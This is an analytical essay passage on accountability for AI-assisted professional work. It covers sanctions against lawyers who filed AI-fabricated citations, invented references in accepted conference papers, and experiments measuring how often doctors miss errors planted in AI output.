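Conferences have also accepted papers with invented citations. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025 and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one, and warned of damage to the conferences' credibility. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium and 17 in those of 2026. In each case, people found the errors by checking papers that the conference had already accepted.

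arXiv has begun to impose sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, which gives its authors something to lose if a moderator notices. The *Lancet* team wants publishers to run automatic reference checks before publication and to screen the papers they have already published. Such checks need no opponent and would catch most invented titles at little cost. They would miss real papers cited for claims those papers don't make, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

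## Choosing the penalty for a lawyer who signs fabricated work

When a court exposes a fabricated citation, the lawyer who signed the filing can lose work and standing among clients and colleagues. The judge can also fine the lawyer, issue a public order or bar the lawyer from appearing. American judges have used all of these penalties, but they disagree about whether a lawyer whose reputation has already suffered deserves a lighter one.

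Many courts that penalize lawyers for signing fabricated work rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A judge who finds a violation may impose a penalty no greater than deterrence requires.

### Warnings, fines and the other side's bill

Some lawyers escape any penalty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* reports that in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, an Oregon law firm promptly admitted to filing two invented citations and took steps to fix the error, and the federal court accepted this response. Others receive a public rebuke. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a March decision in which the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit admonished a lawyer for errors that a reasonable attorney would have discovered while preparing or reviewing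 the brief.

A federal prosecutor in North Carolina received a formal reprimand in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*. *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that he had accidentally overwritten a draft, panicked, had an AI rewrite it and filed the result believing he had reviewed it. He announced his resignation at the hearing. The judge thought the conduct "particularly odious" in a government lawyer and deserving of harsh sanctions, but held that a reprimand was enough because his reputation was already in tatters, according to *Judge Reprimands Former U.S. Attorney For 'Particularly Odious' AI Conduct* (Mealey's, 2026).

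Modest fines are common. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five serious misstatements. One misstatement said a decision had reversed a sanction that it had upheld. The lawyer blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

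Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 per false citation and $1,000 for an invented quotation or a misstated point of law, as Law & Crime reports. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,000 for a brief with invented cases, an invented quotation and invented law. Fixed rates let lawyers know in advance what an error will cost and make it easier to treat similar cases alike. The court can still reduce the total, as it did in March 2026, when it cut a fine from $16,500 to $10,000 for a lawyer with serious health problems, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

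The federal court in Oregon borrowed the tariff of $500 per invented case and $1,000 per invented quotation for *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 such cases and eight such quotations, so the court fined their lead lawyer $15,500. It also permanently dismissed their claims, because the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs had helped to produce the false material. In March 2026 a magistrate judge set the other side's costs and fees at $94,704.38, bringing the total with the fine to about $110,000. The judge ordered a local lawyer who had barely taken part to pay 15% of the costs and fees, about $14,200 (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026).

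Making the lawyer pay the other side's fees compensates those who had to deal with the false citations. It probably also raises d, the chance of exposure, since an opponent who expects repayment has more reason to look up every case. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing lawyers spent on AI fabrications.

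Fines the size of *Fletcher*'s give a self-interested lawyer little reason to check. In the earlier example, looking up a brief's citations cost $300 and half of all errors came to light. For each penalty, the table gives the error rate above which that $300 would be worth spending, ignoring any loss of reputation.

| Penalty | Amount | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Ringo* | $2,000 | 30% of briefs |
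| *Fletcher* | $2,500 | 24% |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 | 12% |
| Oregon's reduced tariff | $10,000 | 6% |
| *Couvrette*, fine only | $15,500 | 3.9% |
| *Couvrette*, fine and fees | $110,204 | 0.5% |

*Calculated as $300 / (0.5 × amount), as if one lawyer paid the whole sum.*

For a tool that errs in one brief in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $12,000. If the fine is smaller, the lawyer's fear of damaging their reputation has to make up the difference.

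### Orders that tell clients, opponents and judges

Some judges have tried to increase the reputational loss directly. The best-known example is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in which a prisoner was suing the former head of the state's prison system. A partner at the large firm defending the former official asked ChatGPT for authorities and added them to two motions without checking them. The lawyer who had drafted the motions signed and filed them without looking up the additions, and the head of their practice group let his name appear on both. The prisoner's lawyers told the court they could not match five of the citations to real authority.

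Judge Anna Manasco wanted a penalty strong enough to make this misuse of AI "unprofitable", which is also what the checking condition requires. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the lawsuit and referred them to the state bar. She gave them ten days to hand her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer in their firm. She also sent the order for publication in the Federal Supplement, the standard printed reports of federal trial courts. She said the publicity would let other clients, lawyers and courts decide whether they needed to protect themselves. If they respond by reading the lawyers' later filings more closely, the publicity raises both d and the stake.

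Manasco refused two requests for leniency. The firm pointed to the embarrassing press coverage, but she replied that courts do not rely on the media to discipline lawyers, the opposite of the view in *Fivehouse*. The firm also noted that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that luck, and thought a lighter penalty because of it would tempt lawyers who are already sure of their conclusions to use AI without checking. But she decided against suspension because an outside law firm had checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the lawyers' earlier filings and found no other fabrications.

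The client's reaction in this case is a problem for anyone relying on reputation. The client, the state attorney general's office, said at the hearing that the head of the practice group was still its "counsel of choice". Manasco observed that reprimands and modest fines have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer.

In *Doe v. The University of North Carolina System* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina noticed apparently invented cases and quotations in the lawyers' filings and ordered them to explain. The lawyers discussed their errors in a bar-journal article, which did not entirely satisfy him, according to Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge*. Such an article can reach lawyers who still believe their tool never invents cases, and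 who therefore have no reason to fear a fine. But it is a milder punishment than Manasco's order because the lawyers choose the wording.

### Removal, suspension and loss of the licence

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed briefs citing invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found the invented cases herself, and in June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the lawsuit. She fined the two out-of-state lawyers who had drafted the briefs $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the two local lawyers, who had allowed their signatures on briefs they had not read, $1,000 each. Aycock presented the case as a warning to local lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp".

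Removal also hurts the client. Aycock had cancelled a March trial and now gave the parties 60 days to replace their lawyers. The plaintiff faced dismissal if he neither found a new lawyer nor chose to represent himself. Other courts have tried to spare the client. Lagesen (2026), in *Williams v. Honl*, made one side's attorneys pay $8,044.25 in fees but let their client file a corrected brief. But Oregon's highest court dismissed a petition over fabricated citations that June, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

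In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit went as far as suspension. A California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs, and the managing attorney signed them without checking the citations. One asylum brief cited two nonexistent cases, which the government's lawyers did not flag in their answer. When the firm noticed, the managing attorney told the court that the errors were typographical and substituted two real cases with similar names, which did not support the argument. At the hearing, his colleague denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded within minutes that it was possible.

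The judges fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from the Ninth Circuit for six months and ordered them to circulate the decision, a requirement similar to Manasco's. For two years, every lawyer in the firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used. The judges said that the sanctions were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour, and that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

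In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much rarer after a prompt admission. Some of that difference may arise because small errors are easier to admit. Almost every error that mattered greatly to a case led to serious consequences. Leniency for honesty gets false citations corrected sooner, but it also weakens the incentive to check them, because a lawyer who plans to confess if caught can expect a mild penalty.

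A suspension can spread from one court to others. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which oversees the US immigration courts, extended the managing attorney's six-month suspension to those courts and to the Department of Homeland Security. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026), the Board rejected his arguments that disclosure or verification requirements would be enough and that his clients would suffer, which it found too vague and speculative. The suspension had originally covered a single appeals court, but because his firm mainly handles immigration, the extension barred him from much of its work.

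The harshest penalties come from the bodies that control lawyers' licences. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for violations in other client matters. When asked to produce the four cases, the lawyer had filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The suspension doesn't show what penalty an AI error alone would bring, because the lawyer had also neglected clients and owed $625,000 for malpractice. The case also illustrates the limits of fines. A federal court had imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025 and agreed to instalments of $250 a month, but the lawyer had paid nothing by the disciplinary hearing the next March.

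### Whether the rising count proves that fines failed

Manasco's main argument for going beyond fines was that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Liu and colleagues also treat the growing number of filings with false citations as evidence that prominent sanctions have not made lawyers careful. This inference is weak. Penalties mainly affect the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation, but the count also depends on how many filings AI helps to draft and how many of the errors anyone exposes.

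Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year and 4% of them contain an invented case. Half of these errors are discovered, so courts record 200 cases. Two years later lawyers file 60,000 such briefs, and fear of punishment has cut the faulty share to 1.5%. Courts now record 450 cases, even though lawyers have become far more careful. Without the penalties, courts would have recorded 1,200.

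By the same reasoning, Manasco's own remedy would count as a failure. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 207 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October, and almost all the later ones came after her order. Oregon's tariff would count as a failure too, since by April 2026 Lagesen was calling a new case the latest in a lengthening series. Neither trend proves that the penalties had no effect.

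Manasco had a better argument in the facts before her. The three lawyers had good databases, training and warnings from their firm, and must have known how embarrassing exposure would be. But two of them did not know that anyone had used AI. They skipped the check because they trusted a senior colleague's citations and thought errors were very unlikely. A heavier penalty would have changed their behaviour only if it made them check citations from people they trusted.

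Penalties may also have been too rare to deter many people. Langham (2026) counts 524 American incidents in 2025, of which 97 led to monetary sanctions and 59 to disciplinary referrals. By late July 2026 there were another 668, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. The share that led to monetary sanctions fell from about 19% to 9%, and the share referred for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Many of these filers were representing themselves and had no licence to lose. Courts may also not yet have decided on sanctions in some of the 2026 cases, so the true fall is probably smaller. Still, a lawyer who reads only about suspensions would get a misleading picture of the typical outcome. If the certainty of a penalty deters people more than its severity, routine small penalties may deter more lawyers than a few severe ones.

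To find out whether a penalty works, researchers would need the error rate per filing. They could check every citation in random samples of briefs from Manasco's district before and after the July 2025 order, and from a similar district whose judges kept to small fines. If AI use and the tools changed in the same way in both places, the difference in trends would be a fair estimate of the order's effect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from one faulty brief in 100 to one in 200, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each period, before adding any from the comparison district. Free citation-checking tools make it feasible to check that many briefs for invented cases, but not yet for misdescribed ones.

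A second design would follow individual lawyers. Many federal courts assign judges to cases largely at random, so among lawyers who make the same mistake, some get a strict judge and others a lenient one. Comparing their later filings would separate the effect of the penalty from the character of the lawyer.

### Lawyers who did it again

The clearest repeat offender is one of the drafters in *Withers*. She apologised to Aycock on January 20, 2026, saying that she hadn't known AI could invent cases. On March 16 and 18, she filed two more documents containing AI-invented authority in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. By then she knew the tool could be wrong, and the undecided penalty gave her every reason to be careful. Aycock learned of the filings before ruling and concluded that the apology had not been sincere.

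The lawyer in *Fletcher* had also received a warning. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case, but declined to fine her and trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence. She filed the faulty reply brief about three months later. Elrod does not say that the earlier case involved AI, so that case is better evidence about warnings in general than about warnings over fabricated citations.

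Clients sometimes persist after a warning too. In the New York case *LeTennier*, the appeals court ordered a lawyer and his client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing the appeal despite earlier sanctions and warnings. Some of the papers may have come from the client, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*.

These cases show that warnings and pending penalties sometimes fail, but not how often. The share of sanctioned lawyers who repeat the error would be more informative, especially if it differed between those warned and those fined.

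### Objections to severe publicity

As sanctions grew harsher, a retired judge and a law professor questioned in *Reasonable or Overreach?* whether some had gone too far (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025). One objection is that compulsory publicity is disproportionate. An order like Manasco's, imposed over five bad citations in two procedural motions, follows a lawyer into every pending case, including those where the work was sound. The publicity also affects lawyers very unequally. A state agency that has worked with a lawyer for twenty years may overlook the order, while a solo practitioner's clients may leave within a week.

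Manasco replied that the harm goes well beyond the motions because the opponent spends money exposing the deception, other cases wait while the judge investigates, and public trust suffers. Her point that others need to know is strong when nobody has checked the lawyer's other work, but weaker in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the audit had found nothing else wrong. A judge could meet part of the objection by requiring notice only in cases whose filings nobody has audited.

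Fair procedure is another problem. Manasco gave the lawyers from Friday noon to Monday afternoon to respond and held a hearing that Wednesday, although she accepted further briefs and ruled two months later. No written rule clearly covered what they had done. Rule 11 exempts discovery motions, which these were, and Alabama's rule on candour forbids only knowing falsehoods. She therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something close to it, and found that signing without any check met that standard. A lawyer could fairly complain of learning this only after signing. She answered that even a spot check would have exposed the citations, and that nobody in the case argued that false ones were allowed.

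In *Lnu*, the judges inferred from the circumstances that the lawyers had knowingly lied. The managing attorney later disputed this before the Board of Immigration Appeals and asked for a hearing, which he had not done in the Ninth Circuit.

Severe penalties could also scare lawyers away from tools that would help their clients. Both appeals courts tried to prevent this. The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing false material, not by drafting with AI, and Elrod accepted that careful use can help. Penalties for misdescribing cases could still deter lawyers, since summarising a holding takes judgment and a careful lawyer can get it wrong. Manasco answered that reasonable disagreement about an authority is not misconduct. The sworn statements about AI required in *Lnu* are harder to defend against this objection, because they target the use of AI as well as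 the failure to read.

### England after *Ayinde*

England's High Court set out its approach in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it decided together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the first case, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The judges listed the available penalties, which range from public admonition and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

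The judges found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any, partly because she was so junior. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also thought written guidance on AI had not been enough, so they told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps, and warned that future hearings would ask whether they had done so. This puts the reputation of the chambers or firm at risk as well as the signer's.

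Tribunals have since gone further against individuals. In September 2026, a UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer over invented citations, pointing to repeated failures to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). The number of recorded UK cases has kept rising since *Ayinde*, but this count has the same weakness as the American one.

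### What happens to careers and income

Evidence about how a sanction affects a lawyer's career comes from a few individual cases, and it is mixed. The prosecutor in *Fivehouse* gave up his job before the judge had imposed any sanction. The immigration lawyer in *Lnu* lost access to the courts where his firm does most of its work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the client still wanted the practice-group head as its lawyer after the errors became public, and he left the case only because Manasco removed him.

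No published study seems to have tracked the earnings of sanctioned lawyers. A researcher could start with court dockets, which list the lawyers in each case, and count a lawyer's new cases in the two years before a sanctions order and the two years after it. Comparing the change with that of similar lawyers in the same district would give a rough estimate of lost business. That estimate could replace the invented $20,000 in the checking condition.

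## Testing whether the signer can catch the error: doctors reviewing AI output

A lawyer can look up a citation, but a doctor checking an AI's reading of a scan has to rely on judgment and may be wrong even after looking carefully. The simple checking condition assumes that a check catches nearly every error. If it catches only a share k of them, a check is worth k × e × d × L to the signer. In the earlier example, the lawyer with the poor tool expected to lose $2,000 by signing a brief unread. If reading the brief caught only 30% of errors, it would save $600 on average, less than the $1,000 it costs.

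A serious mistake can get a doctor sued or end their career. Researchers have tested how well doctors review AI output by planting errors in it and counting how many the doctors miss.

### Planted errors in messages and advice

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and some health systems now use AI to draft the replies. In a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review such drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and the doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

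In Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, which puts k at only 25% to 35%. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so roughly four to eight others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of review would miss these cases. Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

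Training in the use of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

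Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and doctors with faulty advice did so in 76.1%. The second figure understates the effect of the faulty advice, because half of that group's cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right, resisting the bad advice more often than not. Its error rate on those cases would then be about 38%, four times that of the doctors with sound advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

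Citations should make an AI's answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical texts it cited. They rated whether each text supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

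In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They had read the sources, as a careful signer should, but a text can discuss the right disease or drug without proving the answer. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its citations generously.

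Chanda and colleagues also note that although CORA clearly helped the doctors, doctors using it were no more accurate on these questions than CORA alone. A doctor's signature adds a second safeguard only if the doctor corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce.

### Automation bias in reading scans

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they act on the machine's wrong advice.

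Wrong AI output can lead radiologists both to miss cancers and to recommend needless follow-up scans. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say which patients needed a follow-up scan. They read once without AI and three times with results they believed came from different AI products. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of the 90 wrong. To encourage effort, they gave the radiologists a small reputational stake by telling them that a senior colleague would compare their performance with that of their peers. The five radiologists in the analysis still missed a third of the cancers that the supposed AI called normal, but almost none of these when they read without it. They also recommended a needless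 scan for 86.0% of the healthy patients it wrongly flagged, compared with 51.4% without it.

Eye-tracking suggests that radiologists search less when an AI tool flags nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study by Taib and colleagues in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, their eyes paused slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that Taib attributed this to reduced search effort. The tool's false alarms did not reduce the readers' accuracy. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy breasts that it wrongly flagged when they used it, and 21% when they read alone.

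Experience helps doctors catch AI errors, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of cancer suspicion, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Mistakes when the AI was wrong | Mistakes in the comparison |
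|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 33.0% of cancers missed | 2.7%, same X-rays without AI |
| Taib and colleagues | 61% of cancers missed | 29%, same mammograms without AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced readers | 80.2% misrated | 20.3%, when the AI was right |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced readers | 54.5% misrated | 17.7%, when the AI was right |

*The figures for Bernstein and colleagues come from the session in which the AI's result would stay on file. Those for Taib and colleagues are for the median reader.*

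A doctor can read a scan correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside AI estimates that were sometimes wrong. Even when they categorised an image correctly, they followed the AI's error on what to do next in 19.4% of cases. Doctors who sign are usually taking responsibility for that decision.

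Other studies found doctors more resistant to AI errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which two readers assess each mammogram. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that reading came from an AI rather than a human colleague. So doctors may defer more to a colleague's mistakes than to a machine's. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that doctors trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

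The planted errors were also far more common than errors in a good tool. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists using it corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it. A tool this accurate does much more good than harm even if doctors accept all its errors. But doctors see errors less often in practice than in the experiments, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. The risk of harming a patient or being sued may also make doctors more careful than they are in an experiment, so nobody can say whether the experimental figures are too high or too low.

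### Whether accountability makes people check

If reputation is a safeguard, people who must answer for their decisions should make fewer of these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who did a simulated flight task using a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar benefit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

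Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier and colleagues put them through flight scenarios in automated cockpits, imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter's demand adds little to the accountability they feel, and doctors are in much the same position. Imposing accountability may therefore work best on people who aren't already accountable.

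These experiments are more than 25 years old, and no published trial seems to have repeated them with doctors and a current chatbot. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. But the mammogram experiment did not vary accountability, so the evidence for this advice comes from older work.

Bernstein and colleagues came closest to such a test. They told radiologists in one session that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not be saved. A stored result lets a patient's lawyer see that the radiologist overruled the AI, so that mistake is more likely to be exposed. The radiologists followed more of the false alarms when the result stayed on file (86.0% against 80.5%). They also missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein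 and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its opinion is on record. The study is weak evidence because it had only five radiologists and no possibility of a lawsuit, but it suggests that more accountability can make a signer check less.

### What jurors blame and what doctors fear

In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, explained the fear of disagreeing with AI. He said a radiologist might be right to disagree 100 times, but the one wrong disagreement is in the patient's file for a lawyer to use.

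Experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is realistic. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

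These figures give a radiologist a reason to defer to the AI. Suppose an AI flags a scan and the radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 1%. If every missed bleed led to a lawsuit, jurors sided with the patient three times in four, and losing cost the radiologist $100,000, dismissing the flag would have an expected cost of $750. Ordering another scan costs the radiologist almost nothing, since the patient and the insurer pay for it. Without the AI, ignoring the same 1% chance would have an expected cost of about $560, so doctors already had a reason to order needless scans, and the AI's flag strengthens it.

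An AI that finds nothing has the opposite effect on jurors. They blame a radiologist who wrongly agrees with it slightly less than one who worked alone, which gives the radiologist slightly less reason to keep looking. When the researchers told jurors how often the AI wrongly called a scan clear, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Giving jurors this information is fair to radiologists because it corrects the belief that AI is always right, but it also reduces what radiologists stand to lose by missing the same bleed as the AI.

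How a radiologist uses AI also affects how much they are blamed for a missed diagnosis. In a March 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability.

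Having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's advice may protect them more than their patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice. The researchers had made 30% of the AI's ratings wrong but plausible by shifting them one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own opinion first, they still changed to the wrong rating in 33.9%. Both rates fell by about half when heatmaps showed which areas had influenced the AI, but the heatmap session always came last, after the readers had seen the images twice. An unaided first reading may help more with cancers that the AI misses, because the radiologist searches the whole image without first being reassured that the AI found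 nothing.

Doctors describe both checking AI output and avoiding it. For *It's still 100% on me* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American doctors, from first-year trainees to experienced clinicians, about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. One doctor said "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". All but one said they would form their own view and compare it with professional guidelines before turning to the AI. Almost all would consult a trusted colleague about a difficult case and record the colleague's answer, partly to protect themselves if someone sued.

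Fear also made some of the doctors interviewed unwilling to use the tool. They were unsure whether opening a recommendation would count as evidence that they had accepted responsibility for it, as clicking through a drug-safety warning does in their present software. Several worried that a correction typed into the tool could come up in a lawsuit. One would email the medical director about an error instead, so other doctors would see the same mistake in the meantime. Another preferred not to tell patients about the AI. Doctors who use AI also risk being thought less of by their colleagues. The doctors were describing what they expected to do with an imaginary tool, so the interviews are better evidence of their fears than of how they would behave.

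Heavier liability won't necessarily make doctors check more, according to the model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026). At intermediate liability, doctors use the AI too little because they worry about being sued. At high liability, the company that makes the AI has more reason to invest in accuracy, and doctors rely on the AI too much. Bastani and Cachon described a similar problem, in which a better tool gives people less reason to check it.

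### How long a real check takes

Doctors who want to check also need the time. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives a rare measurement of that time. A radiologist reviewed 100 AI-written X-ray reports beside the images, taking a median of 24.5 seconds each, and found serious errors in eight. Two weeks later, the same radiologist reviewed them again with the AI's step-by-step reasoning, taking a median of 42.5 seconds each, and found the same eight and three more. At 18 extra seconds a report, the second review took about half an hour longer, or ten minutes for each additional error. Part of the gain may have come from seeing the reports a second time.

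*Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a typical primary care doctor's inbox at about 150 messages a day, which take 1.5 hours, or 36 seconds each. To really check a drafted reply, the doctor has to read the patient's question, compare the draft with the latest test results and prescriptions, and think about what it leaves out. At a modest guess of two minutes per reply, checking drafts for all 150 messages would take five hours.

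However, most messages need no reply. In the New York health system studied in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 80% received none. This table shows the checking time if the doctor answers one message in five.

| Time to check one draft | 30 replies a day | 150 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 18 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
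| 2 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 4 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours |

*The doctor has 1.5 hours a day for the whole inbox.*

If a doctor spends two minutes checking each of 30 AI-drafted replies, half an hour of the day's 90-minute allowance remains for the other 120 messages, or 15 seconds each. At four minutes a draft, checking takes two hours, which exceeds the allowance. A doctor can therefore check every reply properly only if very little else in the inbox needs thought.

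The condition for a single message looks easier to meet. Suppose a two-minute check costs $6 of a doctor's time, one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and the doctor, like the lawyer, stands to lose $20,000 if an error comes to light. A check that caught every error would be worthwhile if more than 3% of errors would otherwise come to light. If the check caught only 30% of them, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, that share would have to exceed 10%. The actual share could easily be lower, because a patient who gets a reassuring but wrong answer often has no way of knowing it.

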